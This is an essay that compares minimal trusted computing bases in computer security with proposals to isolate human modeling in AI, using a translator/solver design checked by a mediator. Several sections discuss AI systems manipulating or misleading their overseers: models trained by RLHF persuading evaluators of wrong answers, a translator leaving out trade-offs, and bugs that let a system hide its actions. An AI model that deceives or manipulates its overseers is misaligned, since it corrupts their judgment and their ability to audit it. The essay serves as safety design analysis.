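# Minimizing the trusted computing base as an analogy for isolating human modeling in AI

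## What a trusted computing base is, and why engineers shrink it

A trusted computing base (TCB) is the set of hardware and software components that must work correctly for a computer system to stay secure. Everything outside it can fail, or come under an attacker's control, without breaking that security. The usual example is the kernel, the core of an operating system, which runs with the processor's most dangerous privileges so that ordinary programs don't need them. Some AI-safety researchers have suggested a similar arrangement for human modeling, an AI system's capacity to represent what people believe, want and can be led to do. The question is whether designers can keep this dangerous capacity in one small part of the AI that people can inspect, while the powerful remainder works without it.

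### From the reference monitor to the trusted base

The idea grew out of a problem the US Air Force faced in the early 1970s. It wanted people with different security clearances, including some with none, to share one computer and run their own programs on it. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, reported for an expert panel that no commercial system could support this safely. Guards and locked rooms don't stop a malicious user who has a legitimate account. Teams that tried to break into existing systems had so far always succeeded, and the panel added that a failed attempt would have left the system's security unknown.

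The panel proposed a mechanism called a reference monitor. Whenever a program tries to use data, a device or another program, the monitor checks the attempt against a list of what the program's user may do. One can picture the list as a matrix with the active parties (subjects) down the side, the things they act on (objects) along the top, and permissions such as read, write or execute in the cells. Anderson required that any real mechanism of this kind must be tamper-proof, run on every access, and be small enough for engineers to analyze and test completely. Any program that escapes the check becomes part of the security apparatus and has to meet the same standard.

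One system of the time that failed these requirements was the Honeywell HIS 635 running the GCOS III operating system. The hardware confined each user's program to its own region of memory. But to read a file or print, a program had to call the operating system's supervisor, and most of the supervisor ran with the memory check switched off, so the check did not cover every access. If the supervisor itself is counted as the reference monitor, the mechanism contained 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far more than anyone could analyze completely.

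Nibaldi (1979) specified the trusted computing base in *Trusted Computing Base (TCB)*, written at MITRE, a nonprofit that does research for the US government. She defined the TCB as all of an operating system's access control mechanisms and treated it as an implementation of the reference monitor. She advised designers to find every operation that affects security, put it in the base, and leave everything else out so that reviewers can concentrate on those operations. She discouraged exceptions, even to gain speed.

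Designers found it hard to keep programs out of the TCB. Rushby (1981), in *Design and Verification of Secure Systems*, described the TCB as the kernel plus its "trusted processes", programs outside the kernel with permission to break the kernel's rules. His example is the spooler, the program that queues files for a printer. Military policy, in simplified form, forbade a program to read above its own classification level or write below it. The rule on writing stops a program that has read secrets from copying them into an unclassified file. A spooler has to read everybody's files, so it runs at the highest level. Users want to check on their own print jobs, so the queued files stay at their owners' levels. The spooler should delete those files after printing, but deletion counts as writing downward, so the kernel blocks it. Designers therefore exempted the spooler from the rule, which meant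 that a bug in the spooler could leak secrets however good the kernel was.

Rushby objected that nobody had a theory of what to prove about a kernel combined with the programs exempted from its policy. For one military message filter built this way, verifying the trusted processes took far more resources than its builders had planned. Three years later, Rushby (1984) observed in *A Trusted Computing Base for Embedded Systems* that security kernels themselves tended to become large, complex and unstructured. There is pressure to add trusted code because every useful function that does not fit the policy needs either an exemption or a place in the kernel.

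The US Department of Defense made the term official in its *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria*, known as the Orange Book. *If A1 is the Answer What was the Question*, a personal account by Schafer, who was involved in writing the Orange Book, dates its drafts from May 1982 to August 1983. The Orange Book definition covers all the hardware, firmware and software mechanisms that together enforce a security policy. *Authentication in Distributed Systems* (Lampson, Abadi and colleagues, 1992) gives the definition closest to this report's purpose: a small amount of software and hardware that security depends on, distinguished from a much larger amount that can misbehave without affecting security.

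### Trusted, trustworthy, and the policy

A component is trusted if people rely on it, so that its failure can break the policy. It is trustworthy if there is good evidence that it will do what they rely on it to do. Every user of the Honeywell machine relied on the GCOS III supervisor, though nobody had such evidence about it, so it was trusted but not trustworthy. Shrinking a trusted computing base reduces how much people have to trust, but making the remainder trustworthy still requires review, testing or proof.

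A policy is the property the system must keep, such as "no user reads another user's files". Nibaldi sorted common policies by whether they protect information from being seen or from being changed, and by whether an outside authority or the holder of the information sets the permissions. None of her four policies specifically covers denial of service, so a base could enforce them all perfectly and still let any user halt the machine.

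What belongs to a system's trusted computing base (TCB) depends on the security policy, so the TCB's size can't be measured until the policy is stated. For an online shop on an ordinary server, the policy might be that one account on the machine can't read another's files. The web server program is then outside the TCB, because the kernel stops it from reading other accounts' files. If the policy is instead that no customer sees another customer's orders, the web server is in the TCB, because the kernel doesn't distinguish between customers and only the web server keeps their orders apart.

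### Faults grow with size, and so does the cost of finding them

The simplest argument for a small base is that less code should have fewer faults. If code has on average *d* faults per thousand lines, a component of *L* thousand lines has *d × L* expected faults. Estimates of *d* vary. *The Jury Is In* (Biggs, Lee and Heiser, 2018) cites one study that found 6 faults per thousand lines on average and 0.5 to 1 at best, and another that found between 1 and 3. It calculates that even at 0.5, the 26 million lines of the Linux kernel would contain about 13,000 faults.

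Suppose a program has 100,000 lines and one fault per thousand lines, or 100 expected faults. Engineers rearrange it so that only 5,000 lines can affect whether the policy holds, which leaves 5 expected faults in the trusted computing base. If faults occur independently, the chance that the base has none is still only *e*⁻⁵, which is under 1 percent. If reviewers then find and fix 95 percent of the faults in the base, an average of 0.25 remain, and the chance of a fault-free base rises to *e*⁻⁰·²⁵, or about 78 percent. Reviewing all 100,000 lines equally carefully would take roughly twenty times as much work and leave an average of 5 faults.

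This arithmetic is rough because many faults don't affect security and lines of code are only a stand-in for complexity. The code in a base may well be the most intricate in the system, in which case the number of faults falls more slowly than the number of lines. For this reason, Biggs and colleagues think kernel code is unlikely to be near the low end of the estimates.

### seL4, a small kernel with a proof

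seL4 is the best-documented attempt to make a small trusted base trustworthy. It is a microkernel, a kernel that keeps only basic mechanisms such as memory protection and message passing between programs, and leaves file systems, network code and nearly all device drivers to ordinary unprivileged programs. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) presented a machine-checked proof in *seL4* that the kernel's C code does what its specification describes. The kernel has 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembler. The proof has 200,000 lines and was written for Isabelle, a program that helps people construct proofs and checks every step. Isabelle can also export a proof to a small independent checker, which is similar to the proof kernels that such systems rely on.

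The proof connects three descriptions of the kernel. The first is an abstract specification, which defines what each operation does. The second is an executable specification, generated from a prototype in the programming language Haskell, which fixes the data structures and algorithms. The third is the C code. The team proved that each level refines the one above it. Roughly, let *R* relate states σ of the higher level to states *s* of the lower one. Whenever *R* relates σ to *s* and the lower level can step from *s* to *s′*, the higher level must allow a step from σ to some σ′ that *R* relates to *s′*. If this holds for every step from matching initial states, the C code can never do anything that the abstract specification does not permit.

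Under the proof's assumptions, the kernel cannot crash or enter an infinite loop, and no request from a user program can subvert it. The proof allows user programs to change anything they have access to, in any way, so it covers benign, buggy and malicious programs alike. It therefore makes precise the promise that the larger part of the system can misbehave without doing harm.

The effort was large for such a small program. Designing and writing the kernel took 2.2 person-years, and the proof took about 20. Of those 20, 11 went into work specific to seL4 and 9 into tools and methods that others could reuse. Klein and colleagues expected proving a second kernel of the same kind to take about 6 person-years. They compared their costs with those of conventional certification at a high assurance level, which the industry estimated at $10,000 per line as a rule of thumb, or $87 million for a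 kernel of this size.

Proving the C code correct also tested the fault estimates. Student projects and a port to another processor had exposed 16 defects before the work began in earnest, and the proof exposed another 144. The total was about 18 defects per thousand lines, three times the average cited above, but the code was new and had not been tested like a finished product. Most were simple mistakes. In one place, the code compared a value from the interrupt controller with null, although the controller signals "no interrupt" with a different number. Many could still have crashed the kernel or opened a security hole.

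None of this carries over to a large kernel. About 80 percent of the effort in the first stage of the proof went into invariants, which are statements about the kernel's data that every operation must preserve, such as that each reference points to an object of the right type. New features bring new invariants, and each one must also hold for the old code. Verification effort grows with the square of the code size, according to Cog Systems' *Microkernels Really Do Improve Security* (2018), a repost of an article by Gernot Heiser, who helped build seL4. Scaling linearly from 11 person-years for seL4 to the 26 million lines of Linux gives about 33,000 person-years, while quadratic scaling gives nearly 100 million. Even within seL4, one new feature that touched less than 5 percent of the code took about a person-year to re-verify.

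The 2009 proof assumed that the compiler, assembly code, cache management and hardware worked correctly. It also omitted the roughly 1,200 lines of code that start the kernel. Klein, Andronick and colleagues later extended the proof to the compiled binary, which removed the need to trust the compiler, and to the enforcement of access control (*Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*). Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, still lists the assembly code among the newer proof's assumptions.

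### What a smaller kernel would have done to real flaws

Biggs and colleagues tried to measure how much a small kernel protects the rest of a system. They took all 115 critical Linux vulnerabilities on record in late 2017 and asked what each would do in a hypothetical operating system built on seL4 with all the functions of Linux. They judged each flaw by its effect on a hypothetical bug-free application that needs a network connection, stored files and a display. Two of the researchers rated each flaw separately, and the third settled disagreements. Three flaws had too little information to classify, which left 112.

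| Effect of the microkernel design | Flaws | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Eliminated by the structure alone | 33 | 29% |
| Eliminated if the microkernel is also formally verified | 12 | 11% |
| Reduced to the loss of one service | 19 | 17% |
| Reduced, but an attacker can still read or alter some of the application's data | 43 | 38% |
| Unaffected | 5 | 4% |

For example, an arithmetic error in a wireless USB driver could produce a negative length, which the driver then treated as a very large one, so it copied far too much data from the network into memory. In Linux, the driver is part of the kernel, so an attacker who sends the right packet may be able to run code with the kernel's full privileges. In a microkernel system, the driver is an ordinary program, so the same attack still succeeds but only gives the attacker control of a driver that can communicate with the Wi-Fi service and do little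 else.

The main figure in "The Jury Is In" is that 96 percent of the flaws would no longer count as critical. That figure is generous because it includes 43 flaws that would still expose or corrupt some of the application's data. The firmer result is that 40 percent would disappear and another 17 percent would cause only an outage. Even this rests on judgment. Nobody ran the attacks against a real system, Heiser was rating a design he had helped create, and the ratings assume an application that defends itself, for instance by encrypting what it sends and stores. The paper gives a statistical uncertainty of about nine percentage points. The 43 partly mitigated flaws are in services the application uses, so those services remain in its trusted base wherever the kernel's boundary is.

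Isolation also slows a system down, because programs that once called each other directly must now exchange messages through the kernel. Early microkernels were notoriously slow. In seL4's family of microkernels, a message and its reply take 500 to 800 processor cycles, a fraction of a microsecond, which is far less time than a typical service spends on its own work.

### Splitting one program in two: OpenSSH

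Engineers can apply the same idea inside a single program. Administrators commonly use OpenSSH to log in to remote machines over an encrypted connection. Its server needs root, the Unix account with unlimited rights, to check passwords and start sessions for any user. It also has to read whatever data strangers on the internet send it. In the original design, the same process did both, so one mistake in handling network data could give an outsider control of the whole machine. *Preventing Privilege Escalation* (Provos, Friedl and Honeyman, 2003) describes a remedy called privilege separation.

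1. When a client connects, the server runs two processes. The monitor keeps root. The other process has no special rights and can see only an empty directory.
2. The unprivileged process handles all the data from the network. It negotiates the encryption and interprets the client's messages, which is where most of the code is and where an attacker's input arrives.
3. When it needs something that only root can do, such as checking a password or signing with the server's secret key, it sends the monitor a request.
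4. The monitor checks that the request is permissible, carries out the operation itself and sends back the result. It also decides whether the login has succeeded.
5. After a successful login the session continues in a process that has the rights of the user who logged in, and no more.

Engineers at illumos, an open-source operating-system project, noted in their own design for such a server that the protocol between the two processes is smaller than the SSH protocols the server uses with the outside world. An attacker who takes over the unprivileged process therefore has few requests to make of the privileged one. According to figures circulated in Mueller's mailing-list post *OpenSSH Vulns (new?) Priv seperation*, about 2,500 of the server's 27,000 lines still ran as root after the split. If there is one fault per thousand lines, the expected number of faults in privileged code falls from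 27 to between 2 and 3.

Reducing the number of lines of privileged code would do little for security if the unprivileged process decided whether authentication had succeeded. In *Separating OpenSSH's Privileges For Safety*, a short announcement by Provos, the privileged process, or monitor, makes that decision. If the unprivileged process checked the password and the monitor acted on its report, an attacker who had captured the unprivileged process could falsely report success. The monitor would then open a session for him even if it had no bugs.

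Provos and colleagues found that the split blocks vulnerabilities in earlier versions of OpenSSH, including some that nobody knew about when they built it. Those are better evidence, because the designers could not have fitted the design to them. Root is as powerful after the split as before, and the server still depends on it, but much less code can use it. This works because root is a permission, which the operating system can grant to one process and withhold from another. Because the operating system enforces the separation, its kernel belongs to the trusted computing base, and a kernel flaw that an attacker can reach from inside the empty directory undoes the separation.

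A small component can also guard a large one without holding any special privilege. Rushby described a device that encrypts traffic between a computer and a network. The software on the computer's side is too large and complex to verify, and it has to send some packet headers around the encryption unit unencrypted, so it could leak the user's data through this bypass. His design puts a small "censor" on the bypass to check that whatever goes through looks like a legitimate header. The censor is the only security-critical software in the device. Rushby claimed only that it would reduce the leak to an acceptable rate, since software that controls well-formed headers can still hide a few bits in them.

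### What stays in the base

Some things remain in the base however small the software becomes. Anderson assumed that the hardware, the physical protection of the machine and the identification of its users all worked, but attackers can exploit failures in any of them. One of the five Linux flaws that no kernel design would have helped with was in a phone's touchscreen driver, which needs access to an internal connection between chips. Through that connection, an attacker could overwrite the phone's firmware, which had no digital signature, and take control before the kernel started. A proof about the kernel would not prevent this attack, because the proof rests on assumptions about how the hardware behaves.

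People's inputs belong on the list as well. The Orange Book states that enforcement depends on entering the policy's parameters correctly. If an administrator records the wrong clearance for a user, even a flawless mechanism will enforce the wrong rule.

The specification is the hardest item to remove. Klein and colleagues concede that a proof of an implementation shows only that the code has the same bugs as its specification. They reply that the specification is about a third of the size of the C code and uses simpler concepts, so people have a better chance of seeing what is wrong with it. Somebody still has to read it and judge whether it describes what users want, because a proof cannot establish that. The core of the policy for military secrecy is two short rules about reading and writing, and even those did not fit a printer queue. A policy such as "the system does not manipulate its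 user" would have to be stated just as precisely, and it is far from obvious what the rules would be.

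## Human modeling as a dangerous capacity, and the proposal to confine it

Because rules against manipulation are so hard to write, some researchers would rather build AI systems that lack the means to manipulate. A system with no information about people has little basis for exploiting their weaknesses, whatever its goals are. In *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), Ramana Kumar of DeepMind and Scott Garrabrant of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argued for more work on such systems. They did not consider their arguments decisive, but they objected that almost all practical work on safe AI took human modeling for granted.

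### What counts as a human model

Human values are hard to write down, so researchers usually try to have an AI learn them from evidence, such as what people say they want, what they do and what they approve of. Kumar and Garrabrant call what the system learns this way a human model, and they also use the term for models that predict or imitate other parts of human thinking. A human model is therefore a system's internal representation of people's beliefs, preferences, approval or likely reactions.

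Kumar and Garrabrant distinguish people's actual preferences from procedures for evaluating those preferences. Actual preferences are what people would want after reflection, which they may not fully know. The procedures stand in for these preferences, as when someone is asked whether they approve of a plan after a short look at it. Human models capture the procedures. For example, a program might predict very accurately whether people will say yes or no to a described outcome. It would predict their mistaken answers as accurately as their sound ones, so an AI that searched for the outcome with the highest predicted approval could easily choose one that people would approve of by mistake. This is a case of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being reliable once someone aims at it.

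### Why a human model weakens an audit

The main example is a city that wants a very capable AI to design its mass-transit system. The engineers are not certain the AI is safe, so they first run it in isolation on data from invented cities, including some very odd ones. The designs look reasonable and come with supporting arguments and figures. The engineers must then decide whether to run the AI on the real city and build what it proposes.

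Kumar and Garrabrant think the answer depends heavily on whether the AI models people. If it does not, a design that looks good to the reviewers probably looks good because it is good. If it does, the design may owe its appeal partly to what the AI has learned about reviewers. Let *p* be the share of the AI's designs that are good, *a* the chance that reviewers approve a good design, and *f* the chance that they approve a bad one. The share of approved designs that are good is then

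*pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

Suppose half of the designs are good, and reviewers approve 90 percent of the good ones and 10 percent of the bad ones. Then 90 percent of approved designs are good. If the AI can make bad designs attractive enough that reviewers approve 60 percent of them, only 60 percent of approved designs are good. A human model could also help the AI understand what the city wants and so produce more good designs. But even if 80 percent of its designs were good, only about 86 percent of approved designs would be good, which is still less than the original 90 percent.

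Kumar and Garrabrant describe the problem in terms of mutual information, a measure of how much one thing reveals about another. In their account, human modeling raises the mutual information between the AI's outputs and its auditors' judgment, which makes the audit less independent. Some of this information is harmless, because competent auditors approve of good designs and their verdicts will therefore match the outputs of any AI that designs well. The harmful information is about where auditors go wrong.

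An AI without a human model can still end up fooling its auditors. If engineers reject each design that looks flawed and adjust the AI until one passes, they select for flaws they can't see. Kumar and Garrabrant expect this selection pressure to be weaker than it would be with an AI that models humans, because it acts only when people audit and debug the system. An AI that predicts human approval can apply the pressure to every design it considers.

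*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) provides some experimental evidence. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to produce outputs that people, or a program standing in for them, rate highly. The researchers found that an imperfect reward of this kind taught language models to persuade evaluators even when the models were wrong. They then trained with a reward for correctness and had people judge the answers to 160 questions. Correctness rose, while human approval rose only slightly or fell. The rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose much less than under the imperfect reward.

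The result supports the worry about aiming at human approval. It provides less evidence about whether knowledge of people is dangerous in itself, because both rewards were used to train language models, which learn a great deal about people from text. The experiment changed the training goal without removing that knowledge.

### Why bugs are worse in a system that models people

The second argument is that engineers might make mistakes implementing even a correct theory of safe AI, so Kumar and Garrabrant want systems that differ slightly from the intended design to be safe too. They expect the worst outcomes to depend on information about people. Their toy example is an objective with the wrong sign. With this error, an AI meant to solve puzzles would avoid solving them, while an AI meant to satisfy people's preferences would work to frustrate them.

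A bug of this kind occurred on a small scale in the experiments for *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019). The researchers trained a language model with a reward based on human preferences and a penalty for straying from natural language. A code change flipped the sign of the reward, which alone would usually have produced incoherent text, but it also flipped the sign of the penalty. As a result, the model was trained to write text that was as negative in sentiment as possible but still sounded natural. The researchers called this "not gibberish but maximally bad output". The bug could produce this result without anyone specifying a bad goal, because the reward already contained information about what people liked and only had to be reversed.

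Bugs could also lead a system to manipulate people. A good psychological model would help it predict what its overseers will miss and how they will react, and so hide what it is doing. Security failures are another risk. If an AI cares about satisfying people's values, outsiders could try to extort something from it by threatening those values. Kumar and Garrabrant add two speculative concerns. The first is that a detailed model of a person might itself be able to suffer, and Nick Bostrom calls mistreating such a being "mind crime". The second is that a system built to predict people might develop unexpected agents inside it.

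### Telling legitimate modeling from manipulation

Garrabrant later settled on a different main reason, arguing in a 2021 conversation with DeepMind researcher Rohin Shah that human modeling is hard to oversee. Perhaps after twenty years of work, he said, people could look inside a very capable system and tell whether it was thinking about physics or about people. But he saw no hope of telling whether a system thinking about people was trying to manipulate them or doing its job.

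Honest explanation and manipulation require much of the same knowledge. To explain a transit plan well, a system has to predict what a city official already knows, which points will confuse her and how she will interpret a particular phrase. To mislead her, it would have to predict the same things. An inspector who found these predictions inside the system would not know whether they served explanation or manipulation. A rule against thinking about people at all would forbid a great deal of harmless reasoning, but it would be easier to enforce. Garrabrant hoped that enough useful work would remain possible under this rule.

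Shah replied that human modeling comes in degrees, and that how much an AI does it depends mainly on the task. An AI that works in marketing has strong reason to model people, while one that works on physics has little, even if people supervise its training. Garrabrant answered that the form of supervision matters too. Feedback on the AI's results need not contain much information about people, but if people also judge how it reasons, their feedback will carry information about how they think. Shah accepted this for physics but thought that in marketing such feedback would add almost nothing to the human modeling the task already required.

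Shah was also more optimistic about oversight than Garrabrant. He agreed that a system is harder to oversee when its task is close to manipulation. But he thought that people could judge its reasoning, test it with difficult cases and check its internal concepts for signs of deception, and that together these might be enough to keep a system that understands people from manipulating them. He thought this approach was far more likely to succeed than doing without human models. Garrabrant acknowledged that avoiding human feedback creates a safety risk too, because an AI that has to discover how to reason without people's guidance may reason in ways they can't follow.

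If Shah is right that the task determines how much a system models people, designers have a reason to divide the task. The part that deals with people would need a human model, and the technical part would need much less of one. His optimism about oversight would then matter mainly for the first part.

### Removing human models: STEM AI

The most direct response is to build an AI without human models and use it only where it does not need them. Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, called this approach STEM AI. Developers would train a model only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics. They would use transparency tools, which examine what a model computes internally, to make sure it was not modeling anything else. Such a model should be much less able to deceive people.

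Hubinger assessed the proposal on two questions of safety and two of competitiveness. The first safety question, outer alignment, is whether people would like a model that pursued the objective its developers trained it on. He thought STEM AI would probably fail this test in the limit, because the best possible problem-solver might adopt goals, such as acquiring resources, that put it at odds with people. The second, inner alignment, is whether training produces a model that pursues the intended objective. He hoped that confining the model's thinking to its technical domain would prevent dangerous behavior. That restriction is not quite sufficient, because a model that considers only technical problems could still create another model that considers other things. Developers would have to keep the system from searching for goal-seeking models, or make sure that any model it found optimized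 only its immediate output.

Hubinger assessed competitiveness by asking whether developers could afford to train such a model and whether it would do what people want advanced AI to do. The cost of training would depend on how hard technical problems are for machine learning compared with language. He worried more about usefulness because the restriction rules out many applications, although he noted that advances in areas such as protein folding could bring enormous benefits.

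Hubinger's most serious objection was that STEM AI can't help align later AI systems. Its safety comes from not modeling people, and alignment work requires modeling what people want. It could therefore speed up the development of powerful AI without making that AI any safer. He suggested using it for projects that might help indirectly, such as emulating a human brain on a computer, but was unsure how much this would achieve.

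### Someone has to write the problem down

Kumar and Garrabrant raise an objection to their own position: even in a technical field, an AI without human models needs a well-specified problem. If a city asks for good public transport and the AI can't work out what the city means by that, either people or another system without a human model must turn the request into a precise task. People who write such specifications tend to leave out things they care about, which is one reason researchers turned to learning from human feedback.

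The essay *Alignment as Translation* treats this as the central problem of alignment. It asks the reader to imagine software that can perfectly predict the physical world at the level of atoms. The software would have no built-in notion of a tree or a person, so someone would have to translate a request about trees into its terms. People can do this by hand, much as programmers write assembly code, but this is slow and error-prone. They can give examples instead, but the software may generalize from them in unintended ways. They can reward correct translations only if they have a way to recognize them. And if they ask an AI to translate, they first have to convey to it what they mean by translating.

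Language models have made this last step much easier in practice. They learn from human writing, so a user can describe a problem in ordinary words and expect them to fill in much of what he left out. But to do that they must work out what he probably wants, so the most convenient solution to the specification problem relies on human modeling, the capacity that Kumar and Garrabrant wanted to avoid.

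### Splitting the translator from the solver

The proposal to confine human modeling accepts that some part of the AI must have this capacity and tries to keep it out of the rest. One component, the translator, turns a person's request into a formal problem and turns the result into an explanation for that person. The solver, a powerful component, works on the formal problem, and its designers intend it to have no human model. A component is human-blind if it has little or no information about people from its training data or inputs. It is uncertain whether a solver can be human-blind, because even a formal problem can reveal something about the people who posed it. Shah doubted that a very capable system would remain without information about them.

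A system split this way still has a component that models what people believe and want, and people talk to that component. The design resembles privilege separation in OpenSSH, with human modeling in the place of root access. It departs from the recommendation of Kumar and Garrabrant, who thought that designers should decide early whether to model people at all, and then either do it very well or not do it. Splitting the system lets designers choose differently for each half.

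In their transit example, a city asks for a bus network that fits a fixed budget and helps people who struggle to get to work.

1. The translator asks the officials what they mean, for example which districts they have in mind and whether night shifts matter.
2. It writes an optimization problem. Let *x*ᵣ be 1 if the network includes route *r* and 0 if it does not. Let *c*ᵣ be the cost of that route and *B* the budget. For each pair of districts *i* and *j*, let *d*ᵢⱼ be the number of daily trips, *t*ᵢⱼ(*x*) the travel time on network *x*, and *w*ᵢⱼ the importance of those trips. The task is to choose *x* so as to minimize Σ *w*ᵢⱼ *d*ᵢⱼ *t*ᵢⱼ(*x*), subject to Σ *c*ᵣ*x*ᵣ ≤ *B*.
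3. The solver receives these numbers and formulas, searches for the best network and returns a list of routes. It needs no information about the officials or about why they want the network.
4. The translator explains the routes to the officials in ordinary language and takes their objections back to step 2.

The weights *w*ᵢⱼ encode much of what the city wants. Suppose the budget allows only two networks. The first saves 10 minutes on each of 60,000 daily trips within the city center, or 600,000 minutes. The second saves 25 minutes on each of 20,000 trips from a poor outlying district, or 500,000 minutes. If all trips count equally, the solver returns the first network. If the translator gives trips from the outlying district a weight of 1.5, their savings count as 750,000 minutes, and the solver returns the second. The solver is correct in both cases, but only the translator can judge which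 weights the officials' request implies.

Explaining the result is as necessary as formulating the problem. In the experiment that rewarded language models for correctness, the models' explanations on the question-answering task were generally unconvincing, and evaluators tended to answer that they were unsure. A solver that knows nothing about its audience would probably explain its results even less convincingly. Officials would have little to judge if they received only a list of bus routes with a score.

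### Systems that already work this way

Engineers have already built systems with this division of labor, though to make optimization software easier to use. *Large Language Models for Supply Chain Optimization* (2023) describes OptiGuide, which answers questions about supply chains. A language model turns the user's question into optimization code, a conventional solver runs it, and the language model puts the output into English. If the user asks what would happen under different conditions, the language model changes the solver's input and reruns the solver. The researchers deployed OptiGuide for planning where to place servers for Microsoft's cloud service, Azure. The survey *Large Language Models for Operations Research* (2026) describes a travel-planning system in which a language model puts a request into symbolic form and a mathematical optimizer finds the best route, within several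 seconds.

The system in *Large Language Model Assisted Transportation Planning through a Differentiable User Equilibrium Layer* (Lee, Kim and Sohn, 2026) comes closest to the city's request, although it plans road capacity, not bus routes. A language model turns a non-expert's request into an objective, constraints, available resources and the current state of the network. It then uses a fixed set of functions to call separate numerical software, which calculates how traffic would spread over the roads and how a small increase in each road's capacity would change the objective. With this information, the system can improve a plan step by step instead of trying one alternative after another. Another function checks each plan against the budget.

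Neither half of this system fits the definitions perfectly. The language model does more than translate, because it also chooses which analyses to run and coordinates the search for better plans. The numerical software makes a very simple assumption about human behavior, which is that traffic settles into a user equilibrium, where no driver can get a quicker trip by switching roads. But it has no representation of the user who asked for the plan and will judge it, and that is the information most useful for misleading him.

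*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) applies the same strategy to a different capacity, agency. In its design, a learned predictor answers questions without regard to the consequences of its answers. Goals are pursued only through separate code that people can audit, or through human decisions. The system as a whole can therefore act, but its goals are visible rather than hidden in a neural network's learned weights.

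The predictor's designers move the dangerous capacity out of the neural network and into code that people can read. The translator's designers can't do this because nobody knows how to write an understanding of people as ordinary code, so the dangerous capacity stays inside a neural network. Garrabrant's easy distinction, between thinking about physics and thinking about people, can help inspectors check the solver. It can't help them check the translator, which has to think about people all the time, so they need the distinction he considered hopeless.

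In the bus network, for example, saving time for the outlying district means giving up 100,000 minutes a day in total savings. A translator that leaves this figure out of its explanation may have predicted that the officials would find it confusing, or that they would reject the plan if they saw it.

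## Which component is the trusted one

The officials rely on the translator to state their problem and explain the answer, so it looks like the trusted base. It is also the component best equipped to mislead them, and security engineers usually try to keep such a component outside the base and limit the damage it can do. The analogy with a trusted computing base therefore supports two designs, one with the translator inside the base and one with it outside.

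### Two readings of the analogy

Suppose first that the translator is the trusted base. Like a process with root, it has a dangerous power, so designers put that power in one place and examine it closely. The translator then corresponds to the privileged monitor in OpenSSH, and the solver to the unprivileged process. Designers should make the translator as small and simple as they can, give it no other job, and devote most of their inspection effort to it.

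If the translator is untrusted, designers should expect it to go wrong and surround it with a mediator. The translator is a complex program that takes in whatever people type, much as OpenSSH's unprivileged process takes in whatever strangers send. The mediator is conventional, deterministic software that checks what passes between a model and whatever the model can affect. The translator can then be as large and capable as the job requires, and the inspection effort should go to the mediator.

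Engineers have applied this second idea outside security. Wika and Knight, in *A Safety Kernel Architecture*, describe a small kernel that enforces safety policies independently of the application programs, so that engineers can verify the kernel instead of a large amount of application code. Rushby (1989), in *Kernels for Safety?*, concluded that such a kernel can rigorously rule out certain faults of commission, in which a system does something it should not. For example, a kernel might stop a railway program from showing green signals on two conflicting tracks, but it could not make a broken program let any train through.

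Designers who leave the translator unexamined leave the officials unprotected if no mediator can recognize manipulation. But if a mediator can recognize it, shrinking the translator only makes the translator worse at its job. Present-day AI agents include examples of both designs, and the right one depends on the policy.

### A test for the trusted base

Wagner, in *Design Patterns for Building Secure Systems*, a set of lecture notes on computer security, defines the trusted computing base by what lies outside it: the base must be large enough that nothing outside can violate security. This gives a test. A set of components *T* is a trusted base for a policy *P* if *P* holds whenever the members of *T* meet their specifications, whatever the other components do. Let *b*ᵢ be the behavior of component *i* and *φ*ᵢ its specification. Then *T* passes the test if, for every possible combination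 of behaviors,

(*b*ᵢ satisfies *φ*ᵢ for every *i* in *T*) ⇒ the system satisfies *P*.

The condition on the left puts no limit on components outside *T*, so they may be faulty or under an attacker's control.

Wagner's example is an archive of every email government officials send, with the policy that nobody can destroy a record once the archive has it. If each official's computer saves copies to a special folder, the trusted computing base includes every copy of the email program, every operating system and every administrator who could delete the folder. Wagner then imagines a printer that prints each email on a continuous roll of paper in a locked room. The base shrinks to the room and the printer, which must not run backward and print over old messages. If engineers add a ratchet that lets the paper move only one way, the printer is no longer part of the base. It is no more reliable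 than before, but its faults can no longer destroy a record that has already rolled past. They can still keep new emails from reaching the paper, but the policy covers only records the archive already has.

A system can have more than one trusted base. Adding components to a trusted base always gives another trusted base, and if two mediators each block every violation, either one is enough. Engineers therefore look for a set whose members they can make trustworthy.

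The test is also easy to pass in theory. If the translator's specification is "never manipulates anyone", the translator and the hardware and software it runs on pass almost by definition. This result is useful only if someone can state that specification precisely and find evidence that the translator meets it.

### Three policies for the bus network

The bus-planning system contains the translator, the solver, a mediator, and the operating system and hardware that keep them apart. The officials supply the request and judge the result. Each model has a training pipeline, meaning the data, software and people that produced it. The test gives different results for three policies.

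**The solution is correct if the routes solve the stated problem.** The mediator can add up the costs of the routes and recalculate the travel times. In the earlier example, once trips from the outlying district had a weight of 1.5, the network serving that district was the better one. If a faulty solver returns the city-center network, the mediator can tell from these calculations that it fits the budget, but not that a better network exists. The mediator therefore also needs a proof that no affordable network saves more. A solver that returns the better network may be able to supply this proof. No valid proof exists for the city-center network, so the mediator rejects it.

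With this check in place, the solver is outside the trusted base. The guarantee covers only what the solver returns, and a broken solver may return nothing. The translator is also outside, provided that the mediator keeps its own copy of the problem and sends the approved routes directly to the officials. Otherwise, the translator could edit the problem or the routes after the check. Wagner describes the same kind of attack on a program that checks that a file is an ordinary one and then opens it. The attacker replaces the file between the two steps.

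A problem is faithful if it states what the city meant. The mediator can't check this, because it has no access to what the officials meant, and a weight of 1 and a weight of 1.5 both produce a valid problem. The translator is therefore inside the trusted computing base, and so are the officials, who must answer its questions accurately. They could remove the translator from the base by reading the formula themselves and confirming every weight. But if they understand the formula only through the translator's explanation, they still depend on the translator.

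The solver is outside the trusted base for this policy as long as it can't alter the problem. If its results change the officials' minds, the translator can state what they now want. The next policy covers whether the solver influenced them improperly.

If the requirement is that the system does not manipulate the officials, the trusted computing base includes the translator, because it writes the explanations they read. A mediator could require every explanation to include certain figures, such as the total savings the city gives up by favoring the outlying district. But the translator would still choose the emphasis, order and comparisons, and a fixed rule can't reliably distinguish fair choices from unfair ones.

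| Component | Correct solution | Faithful problem | No manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officials | Outside | Inside | Outside (the policy protects them) |
| Translator and its training pipeline | Outside | Inside | Inside |
| Solver and its training pipeline | Outside | Outside | Inside if the argument relies on the solver's ignorance |
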